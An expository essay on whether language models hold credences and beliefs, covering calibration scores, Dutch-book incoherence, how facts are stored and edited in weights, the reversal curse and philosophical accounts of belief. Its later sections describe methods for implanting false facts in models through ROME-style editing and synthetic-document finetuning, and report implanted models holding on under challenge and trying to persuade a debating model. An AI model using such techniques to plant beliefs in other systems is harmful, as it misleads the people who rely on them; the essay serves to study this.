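*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal and Nikolenko, 2026) applies a related idea to language models, whose single distribution over outputs mixes ignorance with real ambiguity. The method runs several slightly different versions of a model and records the lowest and highest probability each answer receives. It commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability exceeds the highest probability of every alternative. If the versions favour different birthdays for Mara Lind, it returns a set of dates. The method wouldn't help if all the versions had learned the same wrong date.

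### Scoring a system's credences

Expected calibration error measures how badly a system is calibrated, that is, how far its confidence departs from how often it is right. An evaluator sorts the *N* claims into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share that are true, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score instead averages the squared distance between each credence *p<sub>i</sub>* and the truth *y<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

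$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{true}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr| \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose three systems assign credences to the same 20 statements. Nine of the first ten statements are true, but only one of the last ten is.

| System | Credence in each of the first ten | Credence in each of the last ten | Calibration error | Brier score |
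|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.09 |
| C | 100% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

B's Brier score is 0.09, the average over 20 statements, of which 18 contribute 0.1² each and two contribute 0.9² each. C is off by 10 percentage points in both groups, so its calibration error is 0.10. It is completely wrong on two statements, which contribute 1 each, so its Brier score is 2/20, or 0.10.

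System A is perfectly calibrated because half the statements are true, but its probabilities don't show which half. System C is badly calibrated by comparison but much more useful. System B is both calibrated and informative, yet it still gives 90% to a false statement, because one in ten of the statements it rates at 90% must be false for that figure to be accurate. Calibration applies to groups of claims, so it can't guarantee that any single claim is true. The Brier score also rewards honesty, because an agent with credence *q* in a statement expects its best score if it reports exactly *q*.

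Measuring the accuracy of credences also provides an argument for the probability rules that doesn't involve betting. Hofweber and colleagues take it from James Joyce, who published it in 1998. If an agent has credence 0.6 in a statement and 0.6 in its denial, its squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever is true. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would give a lower total of 0.50 in either case. Joyce proved that for any set of credences that breaks the rules, there is another set that obeys them and scores better whatever the facts are.

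Asked for Mara Lind's birthday, a system with no information could give each of the 365 dates, ignoring February 29, a credence of 1/365. Its squared errors then add up to 364/365, or about 1, whatever her birthday is. A system that instead puts all its credence on March 12 scores 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong, since it errs on both March 12 and the true date. It has one chance in 365 of being right, so its expected score is 2 × 364/365, exactly twice as bad as the first system's.

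Spreading probability evenly over the 365 dates doesn't identify the birthday, and it doesn't prevent falsehoods either. If the system asserts every statement it considers more than 99% likely, it will deny every date, one of them falsely, just as a program using the closed-world assumption does. Its credence of 364/365 in each denial already implies one expected error in 365. The system can avoid the false denial only by staying silent, and whether silence is the better choice depends on the penalty for wrong answers.

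### Word probabilities and credences

All this assumes that the system has credences to score. Researchers need a rule for deriving a language model's credence in a proposition from its token probabilities, and Keeling and Street examine three. Suppose someone asks a model whether Mara Lind is a harbour inspector, and the model assigns a probability of 50% to "yes" as the next word, 10% to "sure", 20% to "no", 12% to "probably", and 8% to irrelevant words.

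The simplest rule takes the probability of "yes", 0.50, as the credence, but this ignores "sure", which means the same thing here. The second rule adds up the probabilities of all the affirmative words, which gives 0.60, but words that have nothing to do with her job then lower the credence. The third rule leaves those words out by dividing the affirmative total by the sum of the affirmative and negative totals, which gives 0.60/0.80 = 0.75.

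Hofweber and colleagues defend essentially the third rule. In their notation, as(*p*) is the total probability of all the ways to assent after the question "Is it the case that *p*?", and ds(*p*) is the total for dissent:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

They argue that, other things being equal, a model that is more confident in a proposition will give "yes" a higher probability. The formula also works for any proposition and uses only numbers the model already computes.

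Keeling and Street object that it ignores "probably", which expresses an attitude to the proposition just as "yes" does. They see no obvious way to merge a 70% probability of "yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" into one number. Hofweber and colleagues leave such expressions out deliberately, because if hedges counted towards a model's credences, nobody could check whether the two match. In "I am quite sure that *p*", they count only the assertion of *p* and treat the rest as a comment on the speaker's own certainty. This is reasonable for "I am quite sure", but "probably" on its own contains no unhedged assertion to count.

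The probabilities also depend on the form of the question. Suppose a model gives "yes" a normalized probability of 30% when asked whether Mara Lind's birthday is March 12, and does the same for every other date. Read as credences, these would add up to about 110 instead of 1, and a bookmaker could charge the model $109.50 for tickets that pay $1 in total. If the same model is asked for the date in an open question, its probabilities for all the possible answers can't add up to more than 1. Hofweber and colleagues' definition deliberately doesn't require credences to add up to 1, so they would count the yes-or-no figures against the model's rationality rather than the definition. They also concede that the definition would fail for a model that lies.

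*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) predicted such Dutch books because a model can give two equivalent sentences different probabilities. It reports that ChatGPT failed to recognize some equivalences, which left it open to a Dutch book. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested models on claims whose truth is uncertain and also found that the models of the time lacked coherent probabilities.

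Andrews and Sarkar (2026) ran the most thorough test so far in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They asked 15 models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for the probabilities of share price movements, with each question in a separate session. One model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other, although the first two add up to 0.7833. The researchers then treated each model's probabilities as betting prices and computed the largest profit a bettor could guarantee. This profit averaged about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Models with more coherent answers also tended to be more accurate, though coherence does not guarantee accuracy.

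Random sampling doesn't explain the incoherence of GPT-OSS-120B, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five rounds. Irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", increased it, in the worst case about tenfold. When the researchers put all 14 questions about a share in a single prompt, the incoherence almost vanished. The model can evidently make its figures consistent when they appear together, but that is different from having a settled credence that determines its answer to each question. Andrews and Sarkar describe coherence as a property of the responses, which may or may not reflect "true" beliefs.

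Some of the evidence is more positive. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models update their probabilities more consistently with the theorem. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated probabilities from models' internal states and found that they were rarely exactly coherent but usually needed only modest adjustment to become so. The paper treats these probabilities as estimates, not as direct readings of a unique hidden credence.

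Part of the dispute is about the word "belief". Decision theorists routinely use it for whatever probabilities they elicit from an agent. In Jessica's satirical post *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a speaker who uses it this way for a language model meets so many objections that the "beliefs" end up being called "pseudo-probability vectors". Keeling and Street use the word in a stronger sense, for a mental state that helps cause behaviour, and they consider the evidence that models have such states inconclusive.

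*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) asks instead whether ascribing a credence to a model helps to predict what it does. It treats the answer to each prompt as an imperfect measurement of one underlying state, then tests whether that state accounts for the model's decisions in screening for kidney disease, playing the deception game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Ascribing beliefs proved useful for highly capable models, and the probabilities these models stated in words were fairly good measurements of their beliefs. This supports using a stated probability as a rough guide to how such a model will act on similar tasks, although an irrelevant remark, such as one about a phone battery, may still change the probability it states.

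## How a language model stores facts in its weights

A language model asked who owns Beats Music will probably answer "Apple", though nobody wrote that fact into it or could find it by reading its files. Training adjusted the model's weights until "Apple" became the likely next word. Researchers use the term "parametric knowledge" for information that a model can produce from its weights, without looking anything up. If this really is knowledge, a machine can know things without containing the readable statements that Brian Cantwell Smith's hypothesis requires.

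### Filling in the blank

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, tested whether a language model could serve as a knowledge base. They took facts such as (Dante, born-in, Florence) and rewrote each as a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". The model then ranked about 21,000 words to fill the gap. By their definition, a model knows a fact if it predicts the missing word. This approach needs no one to choose the relations or enter the facts, which took up most of the labour on Cyc.

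The best model was BERT-large, a Google model trained to fill gaps in Wikipedia articles and books. On general questions, the right word was among its top ten guesses 57.1% of the time, compared with 63.5% for a knowledge base that a purpose-built program had extracted from text. BERT-large had only 340 million weights, and later models recall far more facts.

Such scores may not measure knowledge. *CoLAKE* (2020) reports that the smaller BERT-base ranked the right word first for 32.5% of one large set of facts, but for only 11.4% of a set about people's births and deaths. On versions of the two sets without the easy items, its scores fell to 23.3% and 5.7%. A model can do well on easy items by guessing, for example that someone with an Italian name was born in Rome, and under the definition, a lucky guess counts as knowledge. Petroni and colleagues pointed out that the scores could also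 be too low, because rewording a sentence sometimes gave better results.

### One fact through the layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Both add their results to the token's list of numbers, or vector, so the vector for token *i* after layer *ℓ* is

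$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where *a* comes from attention and *m* from the feed-forward part.

Mor Geva and others proposed in 2021 that the feed-forward part works like a memory. Leaving out some details, its output for an input vector *x* is

$$m = \sum_j \sigma(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j$$

Each *k<sub>j</sub>* is a "key", or pattern, and *v<sub>j</sub>* is the "value" that the network adds if the input matches that key. The function σ passes on strong matches and suppresses most weak ones. For instance, if a key matches the vector for "Beats Music", its value could make "Apple" more probable.

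In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced such facts through two early open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each that the model completed correctly. In "Beats Music is owned by", recall begins at "Music", the last token of the subject. Feed-forward parts in the early layers add associations to that token's vector. When the researchers converted such vectors into words, the results for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the middle and upper layers, close to half of the 50 top-scoring words for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. These associations are not yet facts, and those for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta".

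Meanwhile, information about the relation, "is owned by", moves to the final token, "by". In higher layers, attention at "by" uses this information to pick the matching attribute, "Apple", out of the vector for "Music". The researchers tested this by blocking attention from the final token, a few layers at a time. The probability of the right answer fell by up to 60% when they blocked attention to the subject in the middle to upper layers, and by 35% to 45% when they blocked attention to the rest of the prompt in somewhat earlier layers.

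Geva and colleagues observed this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions. The attention parts that carry it out often store links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so facts aren't stored only in the feed-forward parts. The balance differs between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that models based on Qwen, a Chinese family of open models, store facts more in attention than in the feed-forward parts. Because Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, their account doesn't cover what happens when the subject is Mara Lind and there is nothing to extract.

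### Tracing and editing a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses a method called causal tracing to look for where a model stores a fact. The researcher runs the model on "Beats Music is owned by" and saves all its internal states. The researcher then runs it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Beats Music", which makes the correct answer, "Apple", much less probable. The noisy run is repeated many times, each time with one saved state restored at one token and one layer. If "Apple" becomes more probable again, that state carried information the answer depends on. The states that mattered most were mainly at the last token of the subject, in the feed-forward parts of early and middle layers.

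Meng and colleagues then tried to change facts at those places with a technique called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies it to a different kind of network, gives the example of making a model complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England". Let *W* be the matrix that holds the values in one feed-forward part. The vector that enters *W* at the last token of "Macron" serves as the key, *k*<sub>\*</sub>. A search then finds an output, *v*<sub>\*</sub>, that leads the model to answer "England". In simplified form, the edited matrix is

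$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying *W′* by *k*<sub>\*</sub> gives exactly *v*<sub>\*</sub>. For any other key *k*, the output shifts by the same amount times (*k*<sub>\*</sub> · *k*)/(*k*<sub>\*</sub> · *k*<sub>\*</sub>). The shift is zero if the two keys are at right angles. But if the key for another French politician gives a ratio of 0.3, the output for that politician moves 30% as far. The full method also uses statistics about the model's usual keys to disturb them less.

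This precision was ROME's main advantage over ordinary further training. On GPT-J, further training made every requested change, but the model then gave wrong answers to nearly 90% of prompts about neighbouring subjects, where its answers should have stayed the same. ROME's edits still worked when the prompts were reworded, and they mostly left answers about neighbouring subjects unchanged. They worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, and carried over to new wordings best at layer 18. Meng and colleagues took this agreement with the tracing results as evidence that they had found both where and how models store facts.

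Peter Hase and others challenged that conclusion in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They compared the layers that causal tracing identified for each fact with the layers where edits to that fact worked best, and found almost no relation between them. This can happen because every layer adds to the same vector, so an edit at any of many layers can push the answer towards "England". A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can override the answer, but not that the layer stored the original fact.

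A model can also store a fact in more than one place. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) trained models on new facts, then transplanted only some of the changed weights into the original model. In one experiment, described in *Localizing finetuned information in transformers*, they trained Google's Gemma on Wikipedia articles about twenty recent films. When they used the new weights only at the first name mentioned and at the last token, the model performed nearly as well as the fully trained one.

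The other main objection is that edits don't carry over to what the new fact implies. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEdit, a more recent method in the same line as ROME, on 24 false facts. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact but failed to produce a coherent belief, and giving it more rewordings of each claim didn't consistently help. The test was hard for such methods because they link one short phrase to another, as in changing the capital of France from Paris to Rome, while the 24 facts were detailed stories that the researchers had to cut into single sentences. It also isn't always clear what a new fact implies because, as in belief revision, logic alone doesn't determine what else has to change. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, the length of the year might change, or something else might keep it the same.

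### Facts that work in one direction

A language model that learns a fact in one order often can't retrieve it in the other. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 correctly answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" (Mary Lee Pfeiffer) 79% of the time, but questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" only 33% of the time. A program with a knowledge base would answer both questions from one stored sentence.

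The key-value account may explain this failure. If the training text usually mentions the actor before his mother, training makes his name a key for retrieving hers, but not the reverse. Models can generally reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so the problem seems to be in storage rather than reasoning.

A model is sometimes right not to reverse a sentence. For example, "Every harbour inspector is a city official" doesn't imply that every city official is a harbour inspector. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore tests only relations with a proper inverse, such as "mother of" and "child of".

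By 2026, researchers had several ways to reduce the problem. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill gaps anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next token, can avoid it. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims that ordinary models can too, with a particular change to their training data. But a model that avoids the failure may still store the fact twice, once for each direction. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training methods on four reversal tests. Models succeeded only if training had also made them predict the name that normally comes first, and their internal states suggested that they stored the two directions separately. So a model that learned Mara Lind's birthday from a staff list might still fail to name the inspector born on that day, unless it had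 been trained in that direction too.

### Implanting a false fact

Training on generated documents changes a model more thoroughly than editing a matrix does. Slocum and colleagues wrote a detailed description of a world in which, for example, bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They used a language model to turn this into 40,000 textbook passages, news articles and other documents of about 500 tokens each. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. False beliefs typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

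To find out whether the model had merely learned to repeat a claim, the researchers measured its "belief depth". Part of this is generality, which is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. The trained models mostly used the false fact in such tasks, except when it was absurd. So did models that had only been given the false fact in a persuasive prompt.

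The difference appeared when the researchers challenged the models. They told each model that its latest training contained something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. They also had another model argue against the false fact over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the false fact, while the trained ones mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made no consistent difference, and models changed sides while reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

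Absurd facts were the exception. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Whether the model "believed" the law depends on the task.

Ordinary truth probes, which read a model's internal states, mostly classified the implanted falsehoods as true. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts, still detected most of the falsehoods. It missed all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended, and three of the five dated before then. Detecting a falsehood doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because the generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have picked up on that.

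Follow-up studies found less generalisation. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, report that models at Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, recalled implanted facts when asked directly but often ignored them in later tasks. A general document about European regulators preferring cautious programming might have no effect when the model revised code, while documents about that specific kind of code worked better. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* similarly found that documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the model's attitude in direct answers but not its behaviour in tasks. Those topics involve values as well as facts, so they aren't a close match for oven temperatures. Still, the three results suggest that a fact's influence depends on how closely the task resembles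 the text the model learned it from.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes a way to make a model act on false facts without a new training run for each one. Sutradhar and Roger trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact in a marked part of the prompt, then put new false facts in the same place. Without this training, 9% of the model's answers to simple questions relied on the new fact without citing the prompt. The figure rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The weights here store a tendency to treat marked text as known, while the new facts are only in the prompt. The model also abandoned a new fact more easily when a user objected than a model trained on that individual fact did. The paper uses "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes the fact.

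Training on individual false facts made the models worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river. This side effect matters for Mara Lind. The shared method preserved most of the models' ability to make this distinction.

### What the weights leave out

A clerk can delete Mara Lind's birthday from a knowledge base without changing any other sentence, but a language model has no separate entry to delete, because the same matrices help produce its answers about everyone else. A model also differs from a lookup table of past text. Millière and Buckner note that models memorize some passages word for word, but their capacity to do so is limited and they also produce text that wasn't in their training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that training a model on a false fact leaves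 signs of that fact in its internal states even when it processes unrelated text.

Some newer designs add an explicit memory. *Memory Grafting* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Engram, which learns large memory tables during pretraining. The paper proposes filling such tables with internal states from another model. The entries are easier to locate, but they are still numbers rather than sentences with reasons attached.

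The weights also don't record where a fact came from. Training on the forged register changes the weights, but nothing links those changes to the register, as a justification would in Doyle's system. Training on a later report of the forgery would add the fact that the register was forged, without removing the dates.

Slocum and colleagues labelled every training document as synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The label weakened belief in absurd claims but barely affected belief in more plausible ones, although the models easily recognized the documents as false when asked about them. Attributing the claims to real institutions, invented ones or none made no difference. Models did not come to believe the claims when they were trained on chats that included an instruction to pretend the claims were true. Repetition mattered much more than the source in these experiments,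 whereas a good reasoner would treat the label as an undercutting defeater.

A missing fact leaves no blank, either. A database returns nothing when someone looks up a name it doesn't contain, whereas a matrix returns an output for any vector. Suppose a very simple memory stores "March" under the key (1, 0) and "May" under the key (0, 1), for two officials with names like Mara Lind's. Her own name produces the vector (0.8, 0.6). The memory then returns

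$$W\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0.6\end{pmatrix} = 0.8\,v_{\text{March}} + 0.6\,v_{\text{May}}$$

which favours March, although neither record is about her. Real networks have many layers and can suppress weak matches, so they could learn to respond differently to an unfamiliar name. But training has to produce that response, because the storage doesn't provide it.

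## The dispute over whether language models have beliefs

The arithmetic that makes a model return "March" for Mara Lind's name doesn't settle whether the model believes she was born in March. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about this, partly because they disagree about what a belief is. Depending on the answer, the mistake "March 12" may be a false belief, a false report of a true belief, or words that express no belief.

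### Beliefs as a way of predicting behaviour

McCarthy took the most generous view. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he wrote that a thermostat could believe the room is too cold, too hot, or all right. He thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people predict or repair the machine. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat isn't much use, because anyone can understand one without them, but it is useful for programs too complicated to follow step by step. On this view, a thermostat that keeps heating a warm room because its sensor is stuck has a false belief.

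The best-known name for this approach is the intentional stance, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone who takes this stance treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. People play against chess computers this way because predicting the moves by tracing the circuits would be impractical. Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail.

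On such views, beliefs and desires depend on each other, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). To believe a proposition is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that proposition and one's other beliefs were true. Suppose an office assistant built on a language model is asked to get a card to Mara Lind on her birthday. If it posts the card on March 10 and books a table for March 12, a belief that her birthday is March 12 explains both actions. If it answers "March 12" when asked but posts the card in May, that belief would explain only the answer.

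Eric Schwitzgebel, another philosopher, identifies belief with a cluster of dispositions, such as saying the thing when asked, drawing conclusions from it, and feeling surprise if it turns out false. If someone has only some of these dispositions, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether they believe it. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes his behavioural criterion for language models, that the model "consistently outputs P" or something similar when asked directly about P. He calls this state "belief\*" because it leaves out dispositions to have experiences.

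Ward and colleagues tested models on sets of statements such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings". A model that accepted the first two counted as coherent if it also accepted the third. The models, now several generations old, could be fairly coherent but showed no clear trend from one to another. The researchers concede that question answering gives only a narrow view of a model's beliefs.

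By Schwitzgebel's criterion, DeepSeek-V3 had no belief about Adam Kalai's birthday, since it gave a different date each time. A model that gave March 12 for Mara Lind in every session, however the question was worded, and planned accordingly would have a false belief, even though nobody had given it a reason for the date.

### Beliefs as internal representations

Goldstein and Levinstein instead examine language models' internal states, and argue that these meet five conditions for representation taken from several philosophical theories. The conditions require that a system's internal states carry information about the world, help cause its behaviour, combine in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from some process of selection.

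Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and others trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. A probe that read only the model's internal states classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. This alone doesn't show that the model represented the board, because the model might have stored a record of the moves and the probe might have learned to reconstruct the board from it.

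The researchers therefore altered the internal states that seemed to represent particular squares. The model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. They also trained a version on games that excluded one of the four possible openings, and it did equally well on that opening, a result that memorizing games can't explain.

The evidence for mirrored structure includes an experiment on GPT-3, an OpenAI model trained only on text. Patel and Pavlick showed it grids of 0s containing a single 1, with examples of the words for northerly and easterly positions. The model then named southerly and westerly positions correctly, and could adapt when the researchers rotated the directions. As for selection, training keeps weights that reduce error, much as evolution keeps useful traits. Unlike genes, weights don't change at random, but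 Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference is irrelevant.

Goldstein and Levinstein also report evidence on the other side. Othello-GPT may choose moves by thousands of one-off rules, and models of GPT-4o's generation failed on simple variants of a logic puzzle about who knows a girl's birthday. They suggest that in such cases the representations are present but very complex and sensitive to context. This explanation could be used to excuse almost any failure unless someone specifies in advance when the representations should appear.

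A belief must guide action as well as represent the world. Goldstein and Levinstein consider it an open question whether language models have stable dispositions to act. Coding agents provide some of the best evidence that they do. They divide a task into parts, write code, run tests and change the plan when a test fails, and a natural explanation is that they act on beliefs about the code.

Ward and colleagues offer another kind of test. Suppose a model tells a user who reports a heart attack to call an ambulance. If it switches to recommending aspirin once the user says an ambulance is already coming, then it gave its first answer in order to get an ambulance there. On multiple-choice questions with this structure, the largest models of 2024 scored almost perfectly for helpful and harmless intentions.

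On the other hand, an agent's goals come from its user's instructions, and many agents start each session without memories. Its pretraining, post-training and instructions may also conflict. Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious problem, since a slight change of wording can produce very different behaviour. They sketch two replies. One is to treat each session as a separate agent with its own beliefs. The other is to suppose that there is a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and to treat the varying answers as evidence of lying. If a model answers "March 12" in one chat and "May 3" in another, the first reply implies two agents who disagree, while the second implies one agent that says whatever serves its goal.

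On the representational view, a confident falsehood can be a false belief, if an internal state represents March 12 as the date and plays the right role in behaviour. It can also be a misreport, if such a state represents May 3 but the model outputs "March 12". If no state represents any date as hers, the answer is a guess.

### Truth as the standard for belief

Hofweber and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that models represent the world, and ask whether any of these representations are beliefs. Tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow doesn't know anything about it. Even a mental representation need not be a belief. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake if it isn't so, whereas a false belief is defective simply because it is false.

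Pretraining doesn't impose that standard. It adjusts internal states so that they help predict text, and a simple but false picture of the world would serve that purpose if it predicted the text best. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with only ordinary pretraining plausibly has no beliefs, and that norms of coherence therefore don't apply to it.

Post-training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly because they help the model answer truthfully, and falsehood becomes a defect in those states. A model trained this way can have beliefs, so coherence norms apply to it. It would be irrational for the model to believe both that Mara Lind was born on March 12 and that she was born on May 3.

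The argument depends on what the reward selects for. Raters can reward only what they take to be true, and they also reward answers for being helpful or well written. Goldstein and Levinstein think that predicting text already selects for tracking the world, because understanding physics helps to predict a physics textbook. The two accounts differ on whether truth has to be part of the task or only useful for it. On Hofweber and colleagues' account, whether a model has beliefs also depends on its history. Two models with identical weights could differ in whether they have beliefs if training had rewarded truth in only one of them, so examining the finished models could not settle the question.

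### Role play, and form without meaning

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, and two colleagues proposed in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that a chatbot is best described as playing a character. The character may be a knowledgeable assistant who believes many things, but it doesn't follow that the model does. Unlike an actor, the model also doesn't settle on one character. Many characters fit the conversation at each point, and sampling picks one continuation.

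Their illustration is the game of twenty questions. A chatbot claims to have thought of an object, answers questions about it, and then names it. If someone reruns the last step, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, so it had never chosen one. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* tested models with a similar game and found that their secret targets shifted between turns unless the target was written in the conversation. A model can evidently talk as if it has settled on something when it hasn't. But we can't infer much from an arbitrary choice in a game about how models handle facts that appear thousands of times in their training text.

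Shanahan and his colleagues distinguish several kinds of falsehood that a model can produce while playing a character. The character may make something up, and reruns will then tend to give different answers. The answer "March 12" would usually be made up in this way. An honest assistant character may instead repeat an outdated fact from the weights, in what they call good faith, and reruns will then give the same answer. The model itself does not hold a false belief, in the full sense of the word, in either case.

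Emily Bender and Alexander Koller go further in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), arguing that a system trained only on linguistic form can't learn meaning, because meaning connects words to something outside language. They imagine two people on separate islands who talk by telegraph, and a highly intelligent octopus that taps the cable. The octopus learns the patterns of their messages well enough to imitate one of them in small talk. But when one islander invents a catapult and wants to discuss it, the octopus can't work out what she means, because it has never seen anything on the islands. On this view, "March 12" expresses no belief, and readers supply whatever meaning they find in it.

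Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the connection to the world can be indirect. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that text shapes the model. A barometer represents a coming storm although neither causes the other. A sufficiently capable octopus might also form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things they can't observe. Othello-GPT supports this last reply, since it recovered the board from lists of moves alone. But Othello is a small world with strict rules, and messages about island life reveal much less about what produced them. Goldstein and Levinstein add that many current models process images as well as text. That narrows the argument's scope but doesn't answer it for models trained on text alone.

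### Speech unconcerned with truth

*ChatGPT is Bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) takes its key term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Hicks and colleagues call bullshit "hard" if the speaker also tries to mislead the audience about his aims, and "soft" if he doesn't. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because its designers built it to produce convincing text and it has no concern for truth. They also reject the word "hallucination" because, on their account, the same process produces ChatGPT's false statements and its true ones, so even "Paris is the capital of France" is bullshit when ChatGPT writes it.

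An advantage of the thesis is that it doesn't require models to have beliefs, but it relies heavily on what they were built to do. Millière and Buckner's warning about the redescription fallacy applies here, since a network trained to produce plausible text might come to track truth in order to do so. If Hofweber and colleagues are right about the effects of post-training that rewards truthfulness, it also weakens the claim that models are indifferent to truth. Defenders can answer that this training rewards models for satisfying raters, and that the desire to satisfy others is a common motive for bullshit among people.

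Another rival description is confabulation, in which people fill gaps in a story to make it coherent. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, cite Sui, Duede and others, who found that hallucinated outputs read measurably more like stories than other outputs do. If so, an observer could detect a difference between falsehoods and truths, although this is compatible with the thesis of indifference.

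Indifference is also an attitude, so it is odd to call a language model indifferent to truth while denying that it has attitudes. The claim is easier to test if it means only that truth plays no part in producing the answer. It would then be false of any model whose output depends partly on internal states that track truth.

### Whether behaviour has to come first

Friedman and Duede doubt that researchers should start by looking for such states. A probe that separates true statements from false ones may have learned to detect "widely believed by experts", because both descriptions fit nearly all the same statements. A state might also shape answers on many subjects without being a belief. The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguishes belief from acceptance, which is treating a proposition as settled for some practical purpose. A clerk might accept March 12 as Mara Lind's birthday when ordering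 a cake but refuse to rely on it when calculating her pension. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same when only the stakes change, whereas acceptance varies with the stakes.

Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers must observe a model across many situations, varying its instructions, the wording of the question, the tools it can use and the conversation so far. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. One of their examples is a study by Geng and others, who asked models for their views on questions such as banning single-use plastics. After the models read about or debated the subject, their stated views shifted significantly, and so did related choices, such as which utensils to pick.

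Friedman and Duede think internal evidence has a role, though not the largest one, and they mostly set aside the question of whether models have mental states.

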